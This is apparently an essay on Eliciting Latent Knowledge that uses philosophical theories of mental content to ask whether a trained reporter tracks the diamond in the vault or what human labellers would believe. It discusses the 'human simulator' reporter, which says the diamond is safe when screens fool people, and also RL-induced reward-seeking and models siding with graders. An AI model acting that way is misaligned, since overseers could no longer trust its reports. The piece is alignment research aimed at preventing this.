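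The order of events inside the predictor also differs from the order inside a frog, where visual processing always starts at the retina. When the vault evaluates a plan, the theft hasn't happened yet, so it can't have caused anything in the latent state, and the predictor has to compute what the plan would lead to. In the simplest case, it calculates that the diamond leaves, then that a screen goes in front of the lens, and finally that the camera records the screen. Christiano and colleagues note that the forecast video comes at the end. The latent state may therefore encode where the diamond is before it encodes what the camera will show, let alone what a viewer would conclude from it.

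Real predictors may not be so orderly. Christiano and colleagues imagine one that makes long-term forecasts from alien principles about how ideas spread, without referring to what any individual person believes or wants. A predictor could similarly make its predictions without using anything that corresponds neatly to a diamond. Demski's *ELK Thought Dump* (2022) makes the related point that inference often runs from effects back to causes, as when a new observation changes a conclusion about the past. A predictor therefore needn't calculate things in the order they happen.

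### A belief can be false

A labeller's belief about the diamond can be false, whereas a magnetic field is neither true nor false. When somebody holds a bar magnet near the water, any error must be in the bacterium. Because beliefs can be false, Christiano and colleagues can say that the direct translator fills in what the human *should* believe, and the human simulator what the human *would* believe. It also means that people can improve the agreement between belief and fact, by checking more carefully or leaving out the scenes they doubt, while the bacteria could do nothing to improve the agreement between the field and the mud.

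Taking the simulator's "Yes" to mean "A person would believe that the diamond is there" also assumes that the distal-content problem has some solution for people. This description makes sense only if people have beliefs about diamonds, and not just about the light that reaches their eyes. The assumption seems fair, since people plainly do have beliefs about diamonds, whatever the right explanation is.

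The owner of the vault can rely on a designer's intentions, which Dretske had to avoid doing. The owner can declare that the reporter's job is to report on the diamond, but that declaration isn't part of the loss used to train the reporter.

Yudkowsky also considers a case where the engineers forbid the AI to use any concept that refers to User2, and make it learn only about the object on the pedestal. The AI might then settle on a property of the object so complicated that it amounts to a model of how User2 would react. A plastic strawberry could have that property. In Artiga's terms, the engineers have dealt with horizontal indeterminacy, the choice among links in the chain, but the error recurs through vertical indeterminacy, the choice among properties of one object.

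The vault also has a property like this. A pedestal can be such that anybody who watched the video would think there was a diamond on it. This property is distal, since it belongs to the pedestal, but the pedestal can have it when the diamond is gone. So even if the reporter's answers were about the vault instead of the labeller, they wouldn't necessarily be about the diamond.

### Two questions about one reporter

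The dispute about the bacterium is over whether its inner state is about the mud or the magnetic field. Both sides agree on how it responds to the bar magnet, and it would swim the same way whichever is right. The direct translator and the human simulator, by contrast, are different mechanisms, and they give different answers when a scene fools people.

There are therefore two things to find out about a trained reporter: which mechanism it has, and what its answers are about. Whether an answer is true depends on both. With the fast screen, the diamond is gone but a viewer would believe that it is there:

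| Reporter | Output to "Is the diamond there?" | If the answer is about the diamond | If it is about what a viewer would believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | "No" | True | False |
| Human simulator | "Yes" | False | True |

The translator's "No" is also true on only one reading. It would be false if it meant that a viewer wouldn't believe the diamond was there. That reading would be strange, since the reporter gets its answer by looking up the diamond's coordinates, and most people who knew this would take the answer to be about the diamond. But they would be inferring what the answer is about from how the translator produces it, and that inference needs some principle to support it.

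Watching the bacterium swim, no matter how long, would not settle what its inner state is about. An observer could tell the two reporters apart by showing them the fast screen, though only if the observer knew where the diamond was. Demski illustrates the general difficulty with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice can judge whether Bob's beliefs are true only by comparing them with her own. If the video has fooled Alice too, she will take the simulator for the honest reporter.

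### Whether content matters for safety

An engineer might say that only the mechanism matters, because if the reporter outputs "No" whenever the diamond is gone, the owner can reject the plan, whatever the "No" is about.

Christiano and colleagues largely take this approach. They don't formally define knowledge, and they also set aside defining honesty or what it means to really "understand" what a model is doing. They see it as an advantage not to get stuck on "thorny philosophical questions about the nature of knowledge". Their reason is that every method proposed so far fails on some example where the right verdict is clear. They think the field will have made significant progress by the time a method is good enough for people to argue about whether the AI really knew.

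A reader's comment on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* goes further and suggests that predictions are all we need. On this view, a horse detector that responds to a cow at night is mistaken only if it leads to bad predictions, for example about what a flashlight would show. If the observer thinks brown fur and black-and-white patches are equally likely, the detector's response just means "horse or cow at night" and isn't a mistake.

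But this test doesn't detect the human simulator. In the case of the fast screen, the predictor forecasts the footage correctly. It could also forecast correctly that somebody who opened the vault would find an empty pedestal. The reporter's "Yes" plays no part in those forecasts, so it doesn't make them wrong. The owner reads "Yes" and wrongly expects to find a diamond, but only because the owner takes the answer to be about the diamond.

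Calling an answer wrong assumes that it is about something. Steve argues in the dialogue that when an image classifier labels a raccoon as a cat, we can call this a mistake because our background standard is that the classifier should pick out real cats. Likewise, a language model that outputs "the earth is flat" may be predicting the next words well. The human simulator has also done nothing wrong by the standard of the loss, since it has matched every label.

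Christiano and colleagues themselves rely on judgements about content when they require the question to be about something "out there" in the real world. In one of their borderline cases, the labellers believe in miasma, and ten people fall ill after a party. Christiano and colleagues would want the AI to answer that miasma was present if the cause was an ordinary infection, because "miasma" should refer to whatever really produces that pattern of illness. They would want it to answer that there was no miasma if a terrorist had used the guest list to poison everybody on it, even though the labellers might infer miasma in both cases. Christiano and colleagues wouldn't reject a training method over such a case, and they regard it as a matter for philosophy more than machine learning. But deciding the case requires a view about what "miasma" refers to, which can't be read off a record of what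 the labellers would say.

This is a good reply to the claim that content is idle, but it establishes less than it may seem to. The owner's question is already about the diamond, because the owner asked it in English and meant the diamond. If the reporter outputs "Yes" when the diamond is gone, the owner can call that a wrong answer without any theory of what the reporter's own states are about. The engineer's objection seems mostly right when the purpose is to reject a bad plan.

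It is less convincing when the owner wants to know which mechanism the reporter has. Demski holds that the central problem in ELK is semantics, or how things get their meaning, and that a solution may need the definition of knowledge that Christiano and colleagues do without. The direct translator is a translator only if the parts of the latent state it reads stand for the diamond. Demski considers a definition on which a belief means an event to the extent that the belief tracks whether the event is true, but concedes that this would connect each statement with a cloud of probabilities instead of giving it one specific meaning.

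Suppose researchers find a neuron in the predictor that is active exactly when the diamond is on the pedestal, in every scene they can check. They attach a reporter that outputs "Yes" when the neuron is active and "No" when it isn't. This reporter does no inference about humans and looks as simple as a dictionary. But Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that such a search could turn up a neuron for "human thinks there is a diamond", and suggest that the neuron's relationships to other neurons might rule this out. Both kinds of neuron would behave identically in the scenes the researchers can check. If the neuron tracks what the human thinks, the predictor is already simulating the human, and the reporter only passes on the result. To find out which mechanism they have, the researchers would need to know whether the neuron represents the diamond or the human's belief about it.

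## Whether more varied evidence singles out the fact

Dretske's bacteria had only one way of finding the mud. His eventual solution depends on creatures that have several ways of detecting the same thing and can learn new ones. Alignment researchers suggest a similar approach to the vault. If one set of labels fits both the human simulator and the direct translator, they would collect labels in other ways, hoping that only the direct translator will fit them all.

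### The rat and the rattlesnake

Garson illustrates Dretske's solution with a kangaroo rat that can detect rattlesnakes by sight or by sound. Either the pattern on its retina or the pattern in its ear is enough to produce the same inner state, R. R can't be about the retinal pattern in particular, because the sound also produces it, and it can't be about the sound for the same reason. Both patterns come from the snake, so on Dretske's solution R is about the snake.

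For example, suppose a snake is nearby on 100 nights out of 1,000. The rat sees it on 60 of those nights and hears it on 60, including 36 when it does both, so it detects the snake on 84. It also has 18 false alarms, 9 from sticks that look like snakes and 9 from dry leaves that rattle. R therefore occurs on 102 nights.

| What R might be about | Nights when it is present, out of the 102 when R occurs |
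|---|---|
| Snake-like pattern on the retina | 69 |
| Rattling sound at the ear | 69 |
| Snake | 84 |
| Snake-like pattern or rattling sound | 102 |

If the rat could only see, the retinal pattern would be present every time R occurred. If it can also hear, R occurs with the snake more often than with either stimulus, but even more often with "pattern or sound".

Dretske saw this difficulty and appealed to learning. If the rat learns that a certain smell also goes with rattlesnakes, R will start to occur on nights when the rat neither sees nor hears anything, and "pattern or sound" will no longer cover every case. At any one time some finite list of stimuli can trigger R, but the list can keep changing as the rat learns new signs, while the snake stays the same. Dretske concluded that if R has a content that doesn't change over time, that content must be the snake.

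Philosophers including Barry Loewer and Daniel Dennett have disputed the details. One objection is that R's content could still be a disjunction, though a very long one. We could list every stimulus that the rat will ever learn, or could ever learn, to respond to, and R would never occur without something on the list. It is also unclear why R must have the same content throughout the rat's life. Perhaps it was about two kinds of stimulus last year and is about three now.

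Garson replies that content should follow function. The mechanism's function is to produce R in response to whatever stimuli the rat's learning recruits, and no mechanism shared by the whole species has the function of producing R for one particular list of them.

This deals with fixed lists, but Garson still describes the function in terms of stimuli, not snakes. R could mean "a stimulus of a kind that my learning has recruited", which would stay the same as the list grew. Whether that reading is plausible seems to depend on how the recruiting works. If the rat picks up a new smell only because it keeps occurring with the rattle, then an experimenter with a recorded rattle and a bottle of perfume could get perfume onto the list. If the learning also depended on what snakes do, such as biting, the rat could later drop the perfume. So adding new signs of the snake helps only if something other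 than the old signs checks them.

### Perceptual constancy

A tennis ball takes up about 2 degrees of the visual field at two metres and about 1 degree at four metres. It looks the same size at both distances because the visual system takes distance into account. White paper likewise looks white both in sunshine and in a dim room. Perceptual constancy is a stable response to an object while the stimulation from it changes, and a constancy mechanism is whatever produces that response.

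In 2018 Peter Schulte proposed that constancy mechanisms give perceptual states distal content. A state that tracks the ball's real size can't be about a 2-degree patch on the retina, since a 1-degree patch can also produce it. It could still be about a long disjunction of patches, each paired with the right distance cues. Schulte therefore added that the content is the state's most natural normal cause, which means the least disjunctive one. If several causes are equally natural, the content is the nearest of them.

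Garson objects that Schulte's main idea is a special case of Dretske's. Constancy mechanisms work within a single sense, whereas Dretske's argument covers any mechanism that turns many different stimuli into one state, including the rat's combination of sight and sound. Schulte supports the narrower claim with the same reasoning and gives no separate argument for the restriction. To the reply that Schulte set out to explain only perception, Garson answers that a more general theory is better, other things being equal. Garson also calls the rule against disjunctions ad hoc, because it gives the right results but doesn't follow from any deeper principle. Dretske only had to point out that some animals keep learning.

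Garson seems right that the two arguments are the same. But Dretske's solution works only for creatures that keep learning. A toad with a worm detector fixed from birth could still respond to a worm across many different retinal patterns. Schulte can hold that this toad represents the worm, but Dretske's point about changing lists doesn't apply to the toad. And if R could mean "a stimulus that my learning has recruited", Dretske needs a further principle too.

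Neither solution excludes the human simulator. A rule against disjunctions would eliminate the rivals in the snake example, which are lists of stimuli, but not the diamond's rival, which is what a person would believe. That belief is also as stable as the diamond, because the labeller has constancy mechanisms too and believes the same thing whether they see the diamond from the left, from the right or in poor light. Showing the reporter the same diamond in 1,000 different ways would therefore leave two common factors, the diamond and the belief. To separate them, the owner needs scenes where the belief is wrong and the label is right.

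### Better labels and better-informed simulators

Christiano and colleagues describe several ways to get such scenes. The simplest is to install more cameras, perhaps watching one another, so that a thief would have to tamper with all of them at once. A trick that works on one camera may be visible on another. A reporter that simulates someone watching only the first camera would get these scenes wrong, but one that simulates someone watching every camera would get them right.

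Christiano and colleagues think extra sensors are sensible but don't want to depend on them, because sufficiently sophisticated plans may get past any given set of sensors, and we can't tell in advance whether they will. They also think it is needlessly dangerous for the owner to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

Another strategy takes the labels from a trusted person who operates the vault by hand and tries to fool the people watching. Christiano and colleagues imagine that the camera's software has 100 vulnerabilities that a human could think of. The operator thinks of vulnerabilities 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. An observer who checked three at random would check the right one only 3% of the time, so a reporter that simulated such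 observers would match few of the operator's labels. The direct translator would match nearly all of them, failing only when the operator had also fooled the predictor.

These labels now depend on the operator's beliefs instead of the observer's, but the operator is human too, so the observer could follow the plan if the operator explained it. Christiano and colleagues therefore describe a new bad reporter, which uses the same human concepts as before but reasons with them as well as it can. In effect, it simulates an extremely patient observer who checks all 100 vulnerabilities. Perfect reasoning would take too much computation, but the reporter doesn't need to be perfect. In their counterexample, it gives wrong answers on the operator's scenes only when the predictor has failed to detect the tampering, and then the translator gives wrong answers too.

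The two reporters differ once the vault's AI uses knowledge that no human has. For example, it might attack the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors. Even the patient observer wouldn't suspect anything, so the new simulator would report that the diamond was safe.

People could learn about transistors. Christiano and colleagues consider using AI assistants to speed up "doing science", their term for all the ordinary ways people improve their picture of the world. They assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest, although people may not find a safe way to train them. Operators who had learned the new physics could stage attacks that relied on it and label them correctly. The patient observer's reasoning would then give wrong answers in training, and the labels would count against a reporter that simulated that reasoning.

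Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is that people may not be able to acquire the predictor's knowledge with the same amount of computation that gradient descent used. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second might take much more computation to train. They want a solution to ELK that adds only a little to the cost of building the AI, since otherwise some developers may go ahead without it. On that budget, human understanding may fall short of the predictor's, in which case a reporter that simulates the best-informed humans possible on that budget will match every label.

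This objection is weaker than the earlier ones in that it depends on the developer's budget. If the developer paid for people to learn everything the predictor had learned, and those people then made no mistakes, there would be no scenes where the predictor was right and they were wrong, so a simulator of them would be as good as a translator.

The most ambitious strategy, imitative generalization, is to learn how people would make predictions after different changes to the human Bayes net, and to search for the change that lets them predict best. People would then use the new net to operate the vault and label the results. This could give them the predictor's knowledge without the slow work of science.

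But the net that predicts best may have no variables for diamonds or robbers. The people using it could forecast the video extremely well and still not know how to answer a question about the diamond. In the earlier strategies, people could at least produce labels, although a simulator also fitted them. Here they may be unable to label anything except the observations.

Christiano and colleagues don't consider this hopeless. They compare it to aliens giving us the code for a simulation of our universe. Science might have taken tens of thousands of years to discover that code, but once we had it, we might need only a few years to work out which parts corresponded to familiar objects. The right correspondence might "click into place". But they can't yet describe how people would recognize it, and training a reporter to find it from human-labelled examples might produce a human simulator again.

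### Comparing answers across scenes

All these strategies improve the labels for individual scenes. The owner could also look at many of the reporter's answers together. Christiano and colleagues give the example of two scenes with nearly identical actions and footage, where tampering is obvious in only one. If the reporter mentions tampering only in the obvious case, people may suspect that it is simulating them.

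Checks like this could work even if nobody knew the truth about any particular scene. Suppose that in 100 scenes a robber puts a screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond. In 60 of them the screen later rips, and viewers realize what happened. The direct translator reports all 100 thefts, while the human simulator reports only the 60 in scenes where the screen rips. Someone comparing the simulator's answers would notice that whether a theft had taken place seemed to depend on a rip long afterwards, which would be very odd.

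The ordinary human simulator fails this test because it treats each scene separately. To pass, a bad reporter would have to account for how each answer compares with its answers about many other scenes. If the owner picks the comparison scenes at random, the reporter can't predict which ones they will be. Christiano and colleagues hope that answering honestly might then be the easiest way to pass.

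The counterexample is a bad reporter that plays the "look consistent game" by giving answers that look consistent across scenes. In the example of the screens, it might answer that clumsy robbers rip their screens and get away with the diamond, while careful ones get scared and leave without it. This is false, but it would explain why thefts and rips occur together. A reporter that simulates someone comparing many scenes can therefore pass the check, even though one that simulates someone looking at a single scene would fail. Simulating the comparison is harder, so the check may still be useful together with a penalty on computation.

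### When the grader is the common factor

Dretske's argument works by varying the stimuli while the object stays the same. Training a model on more kinds of task varies the objects too, and the constant may then be the process that scores the model.

Recent work on reinforcement learning (RL) suggests that this can matter. In RL, a model tries actions, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers worry about one trait in particular, reward-seeking, in which the model reasons about how to get a high score and acts on that reasoning.

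*Physics of RL*, an earlier post on which van der Weij gave feedback, puts forward the hypothesis that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and shows the basic mechanism in a toy model. On each task, the model's expected reward is

E = p·s + (1 − p)·l

Here p is the probability that the model seeks reward, s is its average reward when it does, and l is its average reward when it relies on task-specific skills. If s is greater than l, a higher p means more reward, so training pushes p up. But practice also improves the task-specific skills, and if l catches up with s, training stops pushing p up.

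The variety of tasks affects whether a model learns specific skills or reward-seeking first. If 10,000 practice runs are split across 10 tasks, each specific skill gets 1,000 runs, but across 1,000 tasks it gets only 10. If reward-seeking carries over fully from one task to another, it benefits from all 10,000 runs in both cases. *Physics of RL* finds that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more tasks it takes for reward-seeking to be learned first. This holds if reward-seeking earns more on average at the start and carries over at least as well as the specific skills do.

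The post's author warns readers not to take the details of the model too seriously, such as sorting every run into reward-seeking or not and treating the specific skills as independent of reward-seeking. A reader also points out that arithmetic is useful across many tasks and isn't reward-seeking, so variety favours general skills of all kinds. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates a trait's spread to how strongly the trait correlates with success. In a constructed example, a trait could spread without being part of the reward if it correlated with something that was, but it couldn't spread if the language model never displayed it.

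Apollo Research and OpenAI found that one model sided more with its grader as RL went on. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect, which is some evidence against a general tendency.

Part of this argument carries over to a reporter trained on human labels, although none of this work is about one. Suppose the owner adds questions about fevers and software bugs to those about diamonds. The direct translator needs a separate function for each new concept, while the simulator can use much of the same model of human reasoning for all of them. With a fixed number of labels, adding topics might therefore help the simulator more than the translator. Christiano and colleagues instead suggest training a separate reporter for each narrow kind of question, as part of a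 penalty on complexity. A translator would then need only a few concepts, but a simulator would still need the whole human model. They don't think this is enough when the predictor is very large.

But in the toy model, the push towards reward-seeking is proportional to s − l. If both reporters already match every label, the corresponding difference is zero, so there is no push. Variety could favour the simulator only earlier in training, while the reporters were still making mistakes, or if some of the labels were wrong.

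Unrelated RL tasks may have nothing in common except the grader, but correct labels are also all true. A reporter might learn a general way of reading out what the predictor represents, just as it might learn a general way of simulating people. Which is easier to learn probably depends on the predictor, and arguments about variety alone don't settle it.

Even when the scoring process is the common factor, it may be unclear which part of it a model has learned to pursue. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, reward-seeking is only one of a family of motivations that would do as well as possible in training. The grader's approval leads to a score, and the score leads to a change in the model's parameters. Every task shares this causal chain, so adding tasks still leaves a distal-content problem about which link in the chain the model pursues.

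### Labellers with different blind spots

If varied tasks fall short because they share a grader, the owner could use different graders. This is closer to the rat's situation, in which two senses make different mistakes about the same snake.

Suppose three teams of labellers answer yes-or-no questions about scenes, and each team gets 10% of scenes wrong. A randomly chosen team labels each scene, and the reporter cannot tell which team it was. The table gives the share of labels each reporter would match.

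| Reporter | Teams err on different scenes | Teams err on the same scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 90% | 90% |
| Simulator of one team | 87% | 100% |
| Simulator of the majority | 90% | 100% |

When the teams err on different scenes, the translator matches the labels better overall than a simulator of any one team. That simulator matches all of its own team's labels but only 80% of each other team's, because it disagrees with them whenever either team is wrong. The translator's advantage comes from the variety of teams and would be impossible with labels from only one. But a simulator of the majority view does as well as the translator, much as "pattern or sound" did as well as R, even though it would be wrong about any later scene that fooled two of the teams.

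The second column is worse because every simulator now outperforms the translator. Human labellers may well have blind spots in common, since they rely on the same physics and concepts. Scenes that fool every labeller may also be rare in training and still matter a great deal later, because the vault's search could find a rare plan that produces one.

Labels from somebody who had opened the vault would help more, because they could be evidence against any reporter that simulates people who had only seen the video. But such labels require somebody who can check the vault and get the right answer, and the owner most needs the reporter when nobody can do that.

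However varied the labels are, a reporter that simulates the whole process behind them, including every team and check, will predict them as well as anything can. This is harmless only if that process would also give the right answers about plans later considered for the vault, at least where the predictor has the facts right. Otherwise, training needs something besides the labels to favour the translator.

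## What the reporter was selected for

If the labels can't show whether a reporter follows the fact or a person's belief about it, the way training produced the reporter might. A trait is often selected for only some of the things it does. Collier (2018), in *Seeing Past Causes*, explains this with a distinction from Elliott Sober. Hearts pump blood and make thumping noises. Animals with thumping hearts did better than animals without them, so there was selection *of* thumping hearts. But silent hearts that pumped equally well would have been just as useful, so there was no selection *for* thumping.

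In training, a reporter's answers match both the facts and people's beliefs, and one of these matches might be a by-product, like the thumping of a heart. Karen Neander's theory has an explicit rule for choosing in cases like this.

### Means and ends

Neander begins with what she calls response functions. A system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something else. Suppose visual systems went into a certain state when something red was in view, and selection kept them partly because this response helped animals survive. The visual system then has the function of responding to red by going into that state, and the state represents red.

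As with Dretske's proposal, this doesn't yet exclude the light from the red thing, so Neander adds a second clause. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the theory, a sensory state R represents C, and not some nearer cause, if:

1. selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C; and
2. if selection also favoured it for producing R in response to the nearer cause, this was because doing so was a means to producing R in response to C, and not the other way round.

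The frog's visual system responds to a fly by responding to a pattern on the retina, not the other way around. Because responding to the pattern is the means, the signal is about the thing in front of the frog. Unlike Dretske's later account, this one doesn't require learning, so it covers a frog whose prey detector is fixed from birth.

Carolyn Price and Marc Artiga have questioned whether the second clause is consistent with Neander's basic idea. The two may seem to conflict because the basic idea bases a state's content on what causes it, while the second clause bases it on what a response was good for. Neander can reply that the first clause already excludes anything the system doesn't respond to, such as the fly's nutritional value, so the order of means and ends is only needed to decide among the remaining candidates.

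Peter Schulte thinks the two clauses are consistent but give the wrong content in some imagined cases, and arguably in some real ones, such as smell. In the case of the insects that turn red after eating potassium, the toad's visual system responds to the redness, and through it to the potassium that caused it. If the first response was a means to the second, the clauses imply that the toad's state is about potassium, although all the toad can see is a red insect. They might similarly imply that a smell is about the rotting fruit across the garden, when it seems to be about the odour in the air.

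Applying the theory to a reporter raises a different difficulty. Neander meant the theory for the senses, and it requires that C cause R, but neither a future theft nor a labeller's belief causes the reporter's answer. Ruth Millikan and others have raised a similar difficulty about thoughts of tomorrow, since tomorrow doesn't cause them.

Collier defends a version of the theory without this requirement, on which R represents C if R has the function of covarying with C. The toad brain cells that respond to worms also respond to a distasteful red earthworm, *Eisenia foetida*, which has the right shape but isn't toad prey. Neander would say the cells represent only the worm-like shape. Collier argues that they have the function of covarying with both the shape and the presence of prey, and so represent both. The shape explains how the toad's visual circuit works, and the prey explains why the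 toad attacks.

If covariation is enough, the diamond and the human belief are both candidates for what the reporter's answers are about. But if the answers had both contents, they would be true under one and false under the other whenever a scene fooled people. The owner needs a way to choose between them, so it makes sense to combine Collier's looser relation with Neander's rule about means and ends. Neither philosopher proposes this combination or discusses a reporter.

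### Twenty mistaken labels

Catching prey helped the frog's ancestors survive, while matching the label is what lowers the reporter's loss. Suppose that the labellers get 20 of the 10,000 training scenes wrong because the video fools them, and that the predictor has all 20 right. The direct translator then disagrees with 20 labels:

loss of the translator = 20 / 10,000 = 0.002

loss of the simulator = 0 / 10,000 = 0

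The other 9,980 scenes don't favour either reporter. Every scene that distinguishes them favours the human simulator.

The frog's mistakes have the opposite effect, because they favour a frog that tracks flies over one that tracks the pattern. Suppose the fly-like pattern appears on a frog's retina 10,000 times, and 20 of those times it comes from a speck of dirt on the eye. A mutant frog that could also smell flies might hold back those 20 times and save some energy. A mutant that became even better at responding to the pattern, whatever its source, would snap all 20 times and catch nothing.

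Neander's second clause seems to give an unwelcome answer for the reporter. Tracking the diamond lowered the loss because the labels usually agreed with the diamond, so it was a means to matching the labels. The reverse isn't true, because once an answer matched its label, getting the facts right didn't lower the loss any further. If content goes with the end and not the means, the reporter's answers are about the label, or about the belief that produced it. The clause that moves the frog's content from the retina to the fly would therefore move the reporter's content from the diamond towards the training signal.

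The reporter might learn to predict more than the labellers' beliefs. Suppose that in 5 of the 20 scenes the labellers believed the truth but pressed the wrong button, as Yudkowsky's User2 did after slipping on the banana peel. A reporter that simulated only their beliefs would disagree with 5 labels. One that could also predict the slips would match them all, and tracking beliefs would then also be a means to matching labels. If the slips couldn't be predicted from the latent state, they would count equally against the human simulator and the direct translator. The mistakes that favour the human simulator are the systematic ones, which it can work out from the video and the actions.

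### How many mistakes training can tolerate

Christiano and colleagues recognize this problem, and note that making sure the two reporters tie requires "zero systematic error". They set the issue aside for most of their analysis because they think there are many promising ways to remove or tolerate mistakes, whereas training could produce a simulator even if every label were right. They also argue that a method that favoured the translator on perfect labels would keep doing so with a small number of mistakes, though how small won't be clear until somebody finds such a method.

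To illustrate this margin of error with invented numbers, suppose that developers add a regularizer, a penalty that favours one kind of solution among those that fit the data equally well. It adds 0.030 to the translator's loss and 0.035 to the simulator's.

| Mistaken labels out of 10,000 | Translator's total loss | Simulator's total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | 0.035 |
| 20 | 0.032 | 0.035 |
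| 50 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.035 |

The translator has the lower total as long as there are fewer than 50 systematic mistakes. If the regularizer favoured the translator by only 0.001, there would have to be fewer than 10.

Christiano and colleagues suggest four ways to deal with mistakes, none of which they had tested. One is to train the reporter for approval instead of exact imitation. People compare the reporter's answer with an alternative, and the reporter gets a loss of 1 only if its answer is unambiguously worse. This avoids punishing a translator for arbitrary differences, such as saying "stand" where the labeller said "pedestal". But it wouldn't help with the 20 mistaken scenes, because the labellers are confident there and would judge the translator's "No" to be clearly worse than "Yes".

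The AI critic mentioned earlier would help more with those scenes. Christiano and colleagues expect criticism to be fairly easy for an AI that can predict both the truth and what people will conclude, because it must already understand how they reason. Suppose the critic's warnings lead the labellers to withdraw 18 of the mistaken labels and 500 correct ones. That leaves 9,482 labels with 2 mistakes, about a tenth of the original error rate. Losing the 500 correct labels matters little if the remaining ones are still varied enough to train on.

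Developers could also use fewer labels. If mistakes were independent and occurred at the same rate of 20 in 10,000, 100 labels would have about an 82% chance of containing no mistakes. But it is difficult to train a reporter on so few labels. Letting the reporter share parts of the predictor's network could make this easier, but Christiano and colleagues warn that it could also favour the human simulator, since the predictor may already contain a model of people.

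The last suggestion is to look for labels that affect the reporter unusually strongly. Influence functions estimate how a trained model's answers would change if one training example were removed. Developers could apply them to scenes where the translator and the simulator would disagree, even if nobody knew which one was right. They could then recheck or discard the few labels that were pushing the reporter towards simulation. Rechecking works only if a more careful look reveals the truth, so discarding the label is safer when a scene fools everybody who studies it.

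### If no label is wrong

Suppose these methods succeed and all 20 mistakes disappear. Then no step in training favours the belief over the fact, because whenever the reporter gets a scene wrong, the correction pushes its answer towards both. Anyone who thinks the human simulator's answers are about beliefs because training selected it for tracking beliefs can no longer point to a step when this happened.

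One answer is that claims about selection don't usually depend on finding such occasions. We can conclude that hearts survived because they pumped blood without finding an ancestor with a silent heart, because a silent heart that pumped blood would have done just as well. By a similar test, the reporter was selected for matching labels. Its loss is calculated from labels, not diamonds, so if the labellers had been wrong about a scene, the loss would have favoured the wrong answer.

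That answer works better for labels than for beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that selection requires some variation. Early in training, how well the reporter matched the labels varied a lot, so it makes sense to say that training selected it for matching them. But if all the labellers' beliefs were true, following the beliefs instead of the facts made no difference to the loss. To say which of the two training selected for, one has to appeal to what would have happened if the labellers had been wrong, and philosophers who want functions to come from actual history may not accept that.

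Both reporters would match every label, but a regularizer could still favour the translator if its penalty were lower. We would learn little from this about the content of the translator's answers. In Sober's terms, there would be selection of a truth-tracking reporter, but selection for a low penalty.

### A sensitivity the translator lacks

Neander's first clause offers a better defence of the direct translator. Selection can't have favoured a system for a sensitivity it never had. Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu, devised as an objection to Millikan's theory, shows what follows from this.

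The kimu are imaginary colour-blind creatures. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red and that they enjoy. Each morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only for this reason. But the kimu can't detect snorf, and if somebody plants a red flag among the snorf, the kimu will walk over to it. On Neander's theory the brain state represents red, because it responds to red, even though the benefit came from avoiding snorf.

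The translator is in much the same position as the kimu. It looks up where the diamond is, and it benefited in training from matching the labels. By the same reasoning, its answers are about the diamond. The 20 mistaken labels don't change this, just as an occasional snorf on a hilltop wouldn't make the kimu's state about snorf.

This defence requires dependence, which is stricter than covariation. In the example with 20 mistakes, the translator's answers agree with the labellers' beliefs in 9,980 of 10,000 scenes, so they covary very closely with belief, but they don't depend on it. If a scene changed so that people would believe something else while the diamond stayed where it was, the human simulator's answer would change but the translator's wouldn't. This kind of dependence can also hold for events that haven't happened yet, so it avoids the problem with Neander's causal requirement.

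The two reporters then get different contents even if they come from identical training data. This seems right, but it means the owner can't use the history to work out which reporter training has produced, because the owner must already know what the reporter responds to in order to say what selection favoured.

The reporter's score could help distinguish a translator from a predictor of human labels if some labels are wrong. Suppose the owner holds back another 10,000 labels and has good reason to think that about 20 of them are systematically mistaken. A translator should disagree with about 20. A reporter that matched all 10,000 couldn't have memorized them, since it never trained on them, so a perfect score would suggest that it was predicting the labelers' mistakes. However, the owner would need a reliable estimate of the error rate, and a predictor that made mistakes of its own would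 be harder to tell from a translator.

Training also adjusts a single network by gradient descent rather than choosing between two finished reporters. That network might at first contain a little of both, with some of its computation tracking the diamond and some tracking what people would believe. The 20 mistaken labels would strengthen the second part and weaken the first. The reversed order of means and ends is therefore better evidence about which mechanism training is likely to build than about what a finished translator's answers mean.

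### The people who choose the labellers

Both the loss and the developers' choices affect which reporter the owner ends up with. Developers choose labellers because they expect them to get the facts right. If the developers find mistakes, they correct the labels, and if they catch a reporter giving false answers, they may throw it away and train another.

*Teleosemantics & Swampman* describes a series of selection processes in which gradient descent optimized a language model, a human optimized the gradient-descent algorithm, and evolution optimized the human. The post's author doesn't think a theory of meaning has to trace purposes back to evolution. But the wider process may matter for the reporter, because its developers want it to match labels only as a means of tracking the facts. If their choices count as part of the selection, the order of means and ends is the same as in the frog,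 and the reporter's answers are about the diamond.

But the developers can act only on mistakes they discover. Suppose auditors recheck all 10,000 scenes and correct 12 of the 20 mistaken labels, but the other 8 scenes fool them too. The translator now disagrees with 8 labels and a simulator of the original labellers disagrees with 12, so the audit has put the translator ahead of that simulator. A simulator of the auditors, however, disagrees with none. Where the auditors are wrong, the wider process favours what they believe, just as the loss favoured what the original labellers believed.

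One could rely on what the developers intend instead of what they select. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, whose subtitle refers to "Design Intention and Derivative Reference", argues that a language model's outputs can have meaning and truth-value even though its uses of names aren't connected to chains of human communication. Nicholas Shea, whose theory of content is in the tradition of Millikan and Papineau, also allows a system's designed function to replace one that comes from selection or learning.

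On a view like this, the human simulator's "Yes" is a false answer from a device that isn't doing what its developers built it to do. This seems a sensible way to talk about the vault, but it doesn't make the reporter more likely to do what they intended.

### Human feedback and language models

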